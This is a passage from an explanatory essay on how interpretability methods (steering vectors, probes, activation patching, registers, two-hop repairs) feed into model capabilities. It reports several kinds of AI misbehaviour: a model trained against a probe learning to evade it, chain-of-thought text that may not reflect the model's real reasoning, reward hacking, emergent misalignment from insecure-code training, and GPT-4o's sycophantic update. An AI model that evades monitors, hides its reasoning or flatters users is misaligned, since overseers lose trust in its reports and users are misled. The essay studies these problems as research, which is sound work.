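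Anthropic's researchers used these vectors to monitor and steer models, and also for what they call preventative steering. During fine-tuning, they add the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports that Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. If the added vector already supplies the trait that the training data rewards, training changes the weights less to produce it. The developers then remove the vector before using the model.

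Concept ablation fine-tuning does nearly the opposite. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, remove the unwanted direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

Removing the part of the activation (2, 2) that lies along the steering vector (3, 1) from the earlier example leaves (−0.4, 1.2), whose dot product with the vector is zero. The model can't use the concept while it learns, so it has to fit the data another way. The team applied this to a known problem in which models trained to write insecure code also start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. With the right directions removed, models learned to write the code without the wider change in behaviour.

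Adding a direction and deleting it can both work because each removes the incentive to change the weights along it. Adding the direction already supplies the trait, while deleting it means such a change would have no effect. Neither method is fully reliable. *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt et al., 2025) reports that an early version of the deletion method succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios where the model had to answer one of two multiple-choice questions and ignore the other.

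These methods mainly make fine-tuning safer, but a developer could use them to stop a model from learning any misleading shortcut, which would also make it more accurate on new data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses interpretability both to examine post-training data and to shape what the model learns from it.

### Probes as a reward for reinforcement learning

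Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to use for improving factual accuracy in long answers, because somebody has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, replaced most of that checking with probes.

They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and label the factual claims in answers by Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to find claims and predict which were false. When a probe flagged a claim, the system prompted Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores became the main part of the reward.

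The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims) than the original model, but most of that reduction did not come from changes to the model's weights:

- The trained model made fewer false claims even without any monitoring, which accounts for 10 percentage points.
- Inserting retractions and corrections while the model was still writing made it more careful in the rest of the answer, which accounts for 35 points.
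- The retractions and corrections themselves resolved enough errors to account for the remaining 13 points.

The system also generated 32 versions of each retraction or correction and picked the best one. The original Gemma model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning. So a large part of the benefit came from reading the model's activations as it wrote, and only some from using them as a reward.

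Even with the full system, the monitor missed 44% of hallucinations, and the model responded badly to 42% of those the monitor caught. The model's general abilities stayed about the same, except that its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. It averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it wasn't avoiding hallucinations by making fewer claims. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the system may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes.

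The savings are the most striking result for capabilities. Computing rewards with probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps, while the team estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The team didn't carry out the Gemini run, so the comparison can't show which reward would have produced the better model. But the probes outperformed Gemma's own written judgements by nearly 15 percentage points when choosing among 256 candidate corrections, which means Gemma's activations contained information about its mistakes that was missing from those judgements.

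Training on a probe may make it less useful as a safety tool. A model trained to pass a lie detector could learn to fool it instead of becoming honest. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which makes evasion harder, and saw no sign that the trained model had learned to evade them. They warn that more training could lead to evasion.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this work partly on the grounds that interpretability isn't yet a reliable test of safety. Its author counts preventing reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward, as both safety and capabilities research. The author also accepts using internals for plainly commercial goals, such as cleaner code or better adaptation to a user's culture. Probes built for safety could also help with ordinary product development.

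### Use in products and the size of the gains

Most public evidence of production use involves reading internal representations rather than changing them. According to Web Directions' *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a summary of an interview with Goodfire staff, the Japanese internet company Rakuten uses probes in production to detect personal information in several languages. In the same interview, Goodfire steered the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 in real time. This demonstration shows that steering is technically possible at that size, but not that anyone uses it in production. Both accounts also come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in these techniques.

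Goodfire's *Large Language Models*, a page on the company's website, compares the 58% reduction to the improvement between GPT-4o and GPT-5. This makes the method look better than it is, because the 58% includes the effects of the monitor and of making 32 attempts at each correction. Developers who wanted only better weights would get the 10% reduction.

No major developer appears to have documented a released model that depends on steering vectors, ReFT or rewards from probes. A steering vector would be easy to hide, though, because it can be a small change to the model's existing parameters. But if fixed steering vectors gave large general gains, they should have done better against prompting in AxBench.

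Findings from representation research are therefore among the most directly usable in interpretability, but the gains are mostly modest. Steering usually adjusts a model that ordinary post-training has already turned from a text predictor into a useful assistant. ReFT is a partial exception because it can do some of what ordinary fine-tuning does, but so can LoRA.

Rewards from probes have more potential, because ordinary reinforcement learning lacks a cheap, reliable check for many open-ended tasks. If a probe can provide one at a ninetieth of the price, developers could train on tasks that are now too expensive to grade. Whether this becomes a major source of spillover depends on how probes compare with a conventional reward model trained on the same labels, and whether they stay accurate when training runs much longer than 360 steps on a 12-billion-parameter model.

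## Studies of reasoning models and more efficient reasoning

Researchers have also applied probes and steering to reasoning models, where even a modest finding can save a lot of money. A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

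These models generally do better when they write more, but the operator pays for every token. Better training saves money once per model, while shorter reasoning saves it on every question. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example of the waste. They told Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and asked how old Allen will be in ten years. Allen is 162 × 11/18 = 99 now, so the right answer is 109. The model wrote 1,060 tokens of reasoning. The researchers cut the text off at several points and made the model answer immediately:

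| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

At first the model gave Allen's present age. By 512 tokens it had the right answer, and the rest of the text only confirmed it. Stopping there would have halved the number of tokens, while stopping at 384 would have produced a wrong answer. A method for stopping early has to tell these two points apart without knowing the solution.

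### Probes that detect a settled answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to do this. They split each chain of thought wherever the model changed course with a word like "wait" or "alternatively". Another language model extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and marked it right or wrong. The probe learned to predict that mark from the activations at each piece's last token. In the ages problem, a good probe would give a low probability of correctness at 119 and a high one at 109, and the system would stop at 109.

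On MATH, a set of competition problems, a probe for an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 ranked a right answer above a wrong one 84% of the time. Its probabilities were well calibrated, with an average error of about 3 percentage points. Stopping the model as soon as the probability passed 0.85 cut token use by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 cut token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every problem after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% when the probe was used to decide when to stop, for a similar number of tokens.

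The probe worked poorly on subjects it wasn't trained on. When trained on grade-school arithmetic, it ranked answers to logic puzzles correctly only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. An operator would therefore need labelled examples from each subject.

Later studies predicted which answer the model would end up giving, right or wrong. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and for gpt-oss-120b. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, so they used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give the activations at each token so far. On a cleaned-up version of the MMLU knowledge test, stopping R1 when the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens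 and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

The MMLU saving is less impressive than it looks, because in 215 of 522 responses the probe's confidence was at least 90% from before the reasoning began until it ended. An operator could turn reasoning off for questions like these.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) tested models on problems they could not solve without reasoning, forcing an answer after every sentence. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. On average, this happened 13% to 23% of the way through the text in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test. Probes trained to detect the jump could save 39% of gpt-oss-20b's tokens on mathematics while keeping 89% of its accuracy. A more cautious setting saved 26% and kept 98%. On a set of logic puzzles, the probes saved only 6% of tokens, and accuracy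 fell from 97% to 86%.

### Simpler ways to shorten reasoning

Most of these studies compared probes with stopping at a fixed point, which is a weak baseline. An operator can also interrupt the model, ask for a provisional answer, and end the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high probability or repeats it several times. This requires output token probabilities but no access to activations.

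Dong and colleagues compared rules for stopping reasoning early, tuning each to lose at most 5% of questions. They counted a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but didn't when stopped early. One rule gave every question the same token budget. Another combined the probabilities of the provisional answers, how often those answers agreed and how much text the model had written. A third used a linear probe on one layer's activations. The table shows how many tokens each rule saved with Qwen3-8B.

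| Stopping rule | Competition mathematics | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Same budget for every question | 13.7% | 31.1% |
| Rule trained on provisional answers | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| Linear probe on activations | 14.1% | 18.9% |

The probe was no better than the fixed budget on mathematics and much worse on the other questions. Dong and colleagues caution that they tested one simple probe on one model. Attention probes might do better. But two other studies also suggest that activations add little to signals that are easier to obtain. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested how well probes predict whether a model's final answer is right. Its probe ranked right answers above wrong ones 81% of the time, while a classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of checking, did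 so 77% to 78% of the time. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early in the reasoning, activations added little to a predictor that already included each question's difficulty. Activations could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which is useful for choosing among several attempts.

The simple signals can also stop a model too early. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested two popular rules on five models and five benchmarks. At the first stop signal, the provisional answer was wrong 44% of the time under the confidence rule and 64% under the repetition rule. The models would have got some of those questions wrong anyway, so these rates overstate the harm from stopping early, but they show that a model can be confidently or repeatedly wrong partway through a problem. In the ages problem, a rule that stopped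 after two identical answers would have returned 99.

Developers can also train a model to write less, for example with a length penalty that reduces the reward for long answers. A related method, AdaptThink, uses reinforcement learning to teach models to skip reasoning on easy questions. Dong and colleagues found that AdaptThink cut token use on competition mathematics by 56%, with slightly higher accuracy than the original model, while the best stopping rule they tried on the original model saved 25%. On the broader multiple-choice test, AdaptThink saved 20% and a fixed budget saved 28.5%, and AdaptThink lost 9.5% of the questions. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) instead uses the model's confidence in its provisional answers as a training signal.

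Qwen3 uses the simplest method, a thinking budget that lets users limit the number of reasoning tokens. No developer appears to have documented a released system that stops reasoning with a probe on activations. Cutting wasted reasoning can save many tokens at scale without interpretability. Dong and colleagues calculate that for Qwen3-32B on grade-school problems, a fixed budget saves about 315 million tokens per million questions, and choosing the best rule for the task saves about 460 million.

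### Steering how a model reasons

Steering can change how a model reasons, whereas operators can use a probe only to decide when to stop it. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared 100 chains of thought from R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. R1 more often expressed doubt, tested examples and backtracked (returned to an earlier step to revise it). The paper then identified steering vectors for these behaviours in smaller models trained on R1's output.

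In the ages problem, subtracting a backtracking vector after the model reached 109 could stop it from writing "Wait" and rechecking everything, but doing so at 119 could make it keep a mistake. Steering therefore has the same timing problem as early stopping.

*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) found attention heads associated with checking and backtracking, and suppressed unproductive reasoning by removing part of their activity. This raised accuracy by up to 17.5% and reduced token use by 37.6%, without any training. If the results hold widely, the method is better than early stopping, which at best tends to preserve accuracy. However, no major developer appears to have documented using it.

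Other researchers asked where these behaviours come from. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took a direction from the activations of a base model, which has only been pretrained. Adding this direction to the activations of the reasoning version of the same model made it backtrack, and this did more than make words like "wait" more likely. The base model therefore already represented something that the model learned to use during reasoning training.

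Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how far this goes by building a hybrid of the two models. They first used small sparse autoencoders to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's text into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. The hybrid then works as follows:

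1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which category of step should come next.
3. The hybrid adds the vector for that category to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

Suppose the base model has calculated that Allen is 99 and is about to output that answer, while the reasoning model would check the question first. The hybrid adds the checking vector. If the base model then rereads the question and adds ten years, the reasoning model has supplied only the decision to check, not the arithmetic.

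The table shows accuracy on 500 competition problems. Some of the reasoning models learned through reinforcement learning alone, and others through distillation, which means imitating text from a stronger model.

| Base model | Reasoning model's training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
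| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained only with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. The method steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens for the reinforcement learning models. Choosing categories at random reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

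Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas distillation teaches new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning is well supported for small models. But recovery averaged about 95% for the smallest base model and 68% for the largest, so reinforcement learning may teach larger models something that a handful of vectors can't capture. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models might reflect a failure to find good vectors.

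The hybrid has no practical value as a product. It performs worse than the reasoning model and costs more to run, because it needs both that model and the base model. Any gain would have to come through training. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches models when to use their reasoning skills, developers might find a much cheaper way to teach this. Venhoff and colleagues say their finding could possibly help developers build reasoning models more efficiently. They also cite a study in which a very small set of added weights recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. Nobody has yet documented that the finding made a released model cheaper to train.

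### Which tokens carry the decisions

Research on individual tokens has affected training more directly. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, every token in an attempt gets the same credit or blame for the result. Suppose a model tries the ages problem eight times and gets it right four times. After standardizing the rewards, training gives every token in a right attempt a signal of +1 and every token in a wrong attempt a signal of −1, although most of those tokens did not affect the outcome.

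Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University, looked for the tokens that matter. They measured the entropy of the model's prediction at each position, which is high when many continuations are plausible:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here *pⱼ* is the probability of each possible next token. After working out that Allen is 99, a model might be equally likely to write "So", which leads to the answer 99, or "But", which leads it back to the question. The entropy is then log 2, or about 0.69. After "his age in ten", the word "years" is nearly certain and the entropy is close to 0. Of a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while reasoning, over half had an entropy below 0.01 and only 20% were above 0.672. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait" had some of the highest average entropies.

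The team then trained models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy to update the weights. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Score, all tokens | Score, top 20% | Answer length, all tokens | Answer length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

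The gain grew with model size, which is unusual and makes the result more relevant to large models. Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse. But the method improves training while making inference use more computation, since answers became 24% to 61% longer. Some of the higher score may come from this longer reasoning. The method also saves little computation during training, because the model still generates every token.

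Follow-up studies have questioned the explanation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a random 20% of tokens and kept 97.8% of the score from training on all of them. In a separate comparison, training on only the highest-entropy tokens gave an average score of 34.35, against 34.39 for all tokens. So being able to ignore 80% of tokens doesn't show that the other 20% are special. However, Wang and colleagues had also found almost no gain at 8 billion parameters, and their results for larger models still stand.

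*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) disputes which tokens are the decision points. It found that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly mathematical terms and line breaks, while words like "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" were common among the tokens with the lowest probability. *GMTS* (2026) selects tokens by the size of their gradients instead.

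The clearest case of adoption concerns those improbable words. To keep training stable, reinforcement learning normally ignores a token once its probability has changed by more than about 20% in relative terms. A word that goes from 1% to 1.5% exceeds that limit, while one that goes from 90% to 95% doesn't, so the rule mostly excludes improbable words. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the Chinese company MiniMax found that the rule suppressed crucial words such as "Wait" and "Recheck". For its M1 model, MiniMax introduced CISPO, which limits the size of each token's update but never ignores a token entirely.

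This is useful knowledge about how reasoning works, but it barely counts as interpretability, because entropy and probability come from the model's output. Li and colleagues did use the model's internals, measuring how widely each token's attention was spread. They gave more weight at first to tokens with concentrated attention, then shifted towards the others. This raised the average score from 34.4 to 37.4, so internal measurements may add information that output probabilities don't contain. The teams at Qwen and MiniMax were trying to improve reasoning, so their work isn't spillover either.

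### One finding with two uses

The studies of settled answers are better candidates for spillover, because some of them began with a question about safety. Developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, which works only if the text reflects how the model reaches its answer. Boppana and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, started their project in a training programme for alignment research. They compared their probe with a second language model, which was used to infer from the text which answer the first model had settled on. On easy questions, the probe could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. In one case, R1 wrote that it needed to recall a historical term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option barely changed.

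How much of the text is for show remains unclear. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations were about twice as common when the probe was less confident, and concluded that they usually reflect real uncertainty. Scalena and colleagues found a lot of apparent doubt in the text after the answer had settled. When they altered 20% of the numbers in this later text, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they altered the earlier text. They warn that the later text may still have functions their test can't detect, such as helping with follow-up questions.

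The method's safety and efficiency uses are almost impossible to separate. A monitor can use a probe to detect when the rest of the text no longer affects the answer, and an operator can use the same probe to decide when to stop generating text. Scalena and colleagues used early stopping partly to confirm that the later text was redundant, so the efficiency result was evidence for the safety claim. Omitting that result would have weakened the paper and hidden little, because any reader could add a stopping threshold.

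Access to activations is more useful for safety monitoring than for saving tokens. An operator who wants to save tokens can get similar or better results from a fixed token budget or from the model's provisional answers. For a safety team worried that a model's written answers conceal something, another written answer is weak evidence. Publishing such a probe therefore probably adds little capability at present, even though the method transfers directly. It may add even less for AI agents that work for hours on software, because such tasks often have no single answer for a probe to predict. Boppana's and Scalena's teams both tested only questions with one final answer.

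## Tracing a model's errors to their internal causes

Mechanistic debugging tries to find which part of a model caused an error, whereas a probe can predict that a reasoning model is about to give a wrong answer without showing which part went wrong. A researcher starts from a failure, changes the model's internals to locate the components responsible, and uses their location to design a repair. This seems like the most obvious way for interpretability to improve models, since programmers debug software in much the same way.

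### Activation patching on one wrong answer

The usual tool is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon" instead of "Yoko Ono". The model can recall both facts it needs, because it correctly names the performer of "Imagine" and Lennon's spouse when asked separately. The combined question has two hops, since the model must first identify Lennon, the bridge entity, and then look up his spouse.

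Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a general procedure, which would work like this here:

1. Choose a similar prompt that the model gets right, such as "The spouse of John Lennon is".
2. Run the model on that prompt and save the residual stream at "Lennon" after every layer.
3. Run the model on the failing prompt, but at one layer replace the residual stream at "Imagine" with the saved one.
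4. Measure how far the output moves towards "Yoko Ono".
5. Repeat for the other layers, then for other positions and for smaller components such as single attention heads.

A common measure is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Suppose this difference is 4 on the working prompt, −2 on the failing prompt, and 3 after a patch at layer 8. The patch has then restored

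(3 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 5/6

or about 83% of the correct behaviour. If the same patch at layer 25 restores nothing, the model can still look up spouses, but it needs to have identified Lennon before layer 25.

Such results are easy to misread. Restoring one component changes nothing if the behavior also depends on another that is still broken, and breaking one may change little if another can do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up for about 70% of the effect of disabling a component. The conclusions also apply only to the kinds of prompts tested, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that interpretations can vary with the patching method and measure used.

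A successful patch doesn't repair the model either. In the example, the researcher had to supply Lennon's name to get the right activations, and a user who already knew the name wouldn't need the patch.

### Register tokens

The clearest case of a diagnosis leading to a lasting repair comes from computer vision. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and treats each one as a token. In 2023, researchers at Meta and Inria noticed that DINOv2, a strong vision model, did surprisingly badly with a method that finds objects from a model's internal features, although its predecessor, DINO, had done well.

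In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced the problem to about 2% of the tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers mostly appeared in plain background, where neighbouring patches look alike. A simple classifier correctly predicted a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8%. Yet outliers were much better for identifying the image's subject. On a test of aircraft types, a classifier given one outlier token was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for one normal token.

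Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing background tokens to store information about the whole image. They added a few learned tokens, called registers, to hold that information instead, and the outliers disappeared. The model discards the registers at the end. The table shows three kinds of model trained without and with registers.

| Model | Image classification | Segmentation (labelling every pixel) | Object discovery |
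|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

The repair made a big difference to object discovery in two of the models but little to classification. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) confirmed a classification gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points across the four sizes of DINOv2 available with registers. Since those models have been released, the repair meets the standard for adoption.

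Scale seems to have caused this fault in DINOv2, since outliers appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of training. Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in smaller models of other families, so size can't be the whole explanation. The cause is still unknown.

A more exact diagnosis later made the repair possible without retraining. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP appeared to create the outliers. Copying those neurons' activity into one extra, untrained token moved the outliers out of the image. The same method raised DINOv2's segmentation score from 48.2 to 49.1, matching a version trained with registers. Switching the neurons off in OpenCLIP lowered classification accuracy by about 20%, so the model's performance depended on having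 the outliers somewhere.

Potts fairly lists registers among the improvements that came from interpretability, but they aren't clearly spillover, because the team wanted better image features. A 2020 language model already had extra memory tokens, and Xiao and colleagues proposed a dedicated sink token for language models at about the same time as registers. The diagnosis gave people a reason to use an old idea, much as research on induction heads did for short convolutions.

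### Questions with two hops

Diagnoses of two-hop failures have produced several repairs, but it is less clear whether developers need them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions that models got wrong even though they knew both facts. They proposed that a model sometimes identifies the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the knowledge needed for the second hop. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first became readable around layer 9 when the model was right and around layer 12 when it was wrong. But in two of the six models tested, it became readable slightly earlier when the model was wrong.

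To test the idea, Biran and colleagues copied the residual stream from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it more layers to work out the answer. This back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token patched. However, a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and nobody knew in advance which one to use. Biran and colleagues say that the method isn't practical and that letting the model write out its reasoning would be far more effective.

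Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, turned a similar diagnosis into a trained component. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model answered 52.3% of them correctly, but 42.4% of the time it named the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother. Late layers at the word "mother" already contained her name, and this information strengthened the wrong answer more than the right one. Back attention lets an early layer read from later layers, and then the model runs again. It adds only 0.002% to the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model.

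With back attention, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 8.8% to 42.7%, and its average over five reasoning and arithmetic tests rose from 46.9% to 77.0%. These gains are hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues trained the component for the tasks and compared it with the unmodified model, so ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples might have produced much of the improvement. A better-controlled experiment used tiny models trained from scratch on sums. A one-layer model scored 93.8% with back attention and 83.8% without it, while a two-layer model scored 92.5%.

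The explanation is also disputed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that back-patching works because it compensates for weak recall in the early layers, not because the first hop finished too late. If so, back-patching works even though the diagnosis behind it was partly wrong.

### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

Patching has been more useful for facts that developers add through fine-tuning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts they had learned this way, but could succeed when one was real. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) investigated why. For example, after learning that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, a model can name her new country but may still give her old country's head of state.

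Shi found that the second hop reads the bridge entity from the middle layers onward. In those layers, fine-tuning had not moved the representation of the phrase for the person's country any closer to "Japan". Patching the model's own representation of the new country into those layers raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, regardless of which existing training method had taught the fact, so the second hop still worked.

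The repair adds a term to the training loss:

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here *h* is the residual stream at the end of a phrase such as "her country of citizenship", and *e* is the original model's residual stream at the same layer when it processes "Japan" in a neutral sentence. The term is zero when *h* and *e* match. Another term keeps the representations of other people's countries from changing. The table shows accuracy on 213 two-hop questions whose answers weren't in the new facts.

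| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added terms | Facts the model already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 62% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 63% | 52% |

This is about as good as mechanistic debugging gets. The intervention located the fault, which determined the repair, and that repair works for any fact of this kind. On these questions, a rival method that trained on specially written reasoning examples did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. But the main tests stored each edit in its own small set of added weights, which is much easier than updating thousands of facts together. A developer who needs current facts can also let the model search for them.

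Sometimes the best fix is more training data. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) used patching to show that small models weren't carrying the bridge entity from one hop to the next. The fix was to add examples in which the model simply repeats an entity's name.

### What newer models did without these repairs

Models have meanwhile become much better at two-hop questions. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and made them answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. However, Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

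Ordinary improvements in scale and training probably explain most of this, though the companies don't publish enough to rule out a deliberate fix. Simply adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60%. The numbers supply no information, but they give the model more tokens to compute with.

Looped transformers, which run the same layers more than once, seem suited to fixing the problem of hopping too late, but the design came first. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) traces it to the Universal Transformer of 2019, five years before the problem was diagnosed. *DiscoLoop* (2026) found that looping let a small model combine facts in new ways, though its accuracy was still far from perfect. For most users the problem matters little, because a reasoning model can write down "John Lennon" and then look up his spouse.

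### Diagnoses without a lasting repair

Several well-known errors have good explanations that didn't lead to better models. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of rough rules, each applying to certain ranges or patterns of numbers. This helps explain why models make odd mistakes, but it doesn't suggest a simple repair, since no single component is broken. Back attention did raise the original Llama 7B's accuracy on sums of three numbers from 67.1% to 93.2%, but only after training on such sums. To improve arithmetic, developers have mostly relied on training models better, having them write out their steps and giving them calculators.

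Llama 3.1 8B tended to say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In 2024 the research organization Transluce linked the error to neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. Switching off these neurons could correct the answer, but it would presumably also make the model worse at answering questions about the Bible. Training on more comparisons would teach the model when to treat 9.11 as a decimal.

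The 2025 Anthropic study that traced rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku also examined why the model makes up answers about people. By default, the model tended to say it didn't know. Features that respond to familiar names suppressed this default, and the researchers could make the model invent facts about an unknown person by activating these features. The model could also make this mistake without intervention when it recognized a name but knew little about the person. The study gives a convincing account of one cause of hallucination but didn't use it to improve the model. Prasad and colleagues later reduced false claims by using probes as a training reward, without tracing this circuit.

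### The sycophancy episode

Developers can also fix a serious fault without looking inside the model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

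Results from OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within three days, the company had changed the model's system prompt and begun restoring the previous version.

Potts points out that, as far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or traced the problem to particular activations. OpenAI didn't need to, because its engineers had a short list of recent changes and an older model that worked. A monitor on the model's internals might have caught the problem before release, but so might an ordinary test for sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process didn't include.

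Internal analysis should help more when the link between training data and behaviour is surprising. In 2025 a different OpenAI team, led by Miles Wang, studied why training GPT-4o on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, made it behave badly in general. The team compared the model's internal features before and after training and found one, which it called a "toxic persona", that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The feature could help developers notice such a fault early. But the team had caused the fault deliberately, and needed only a few hundred examples of good behaviour to reverse it. A developer might well have tried that remedy without knowing about the feature.

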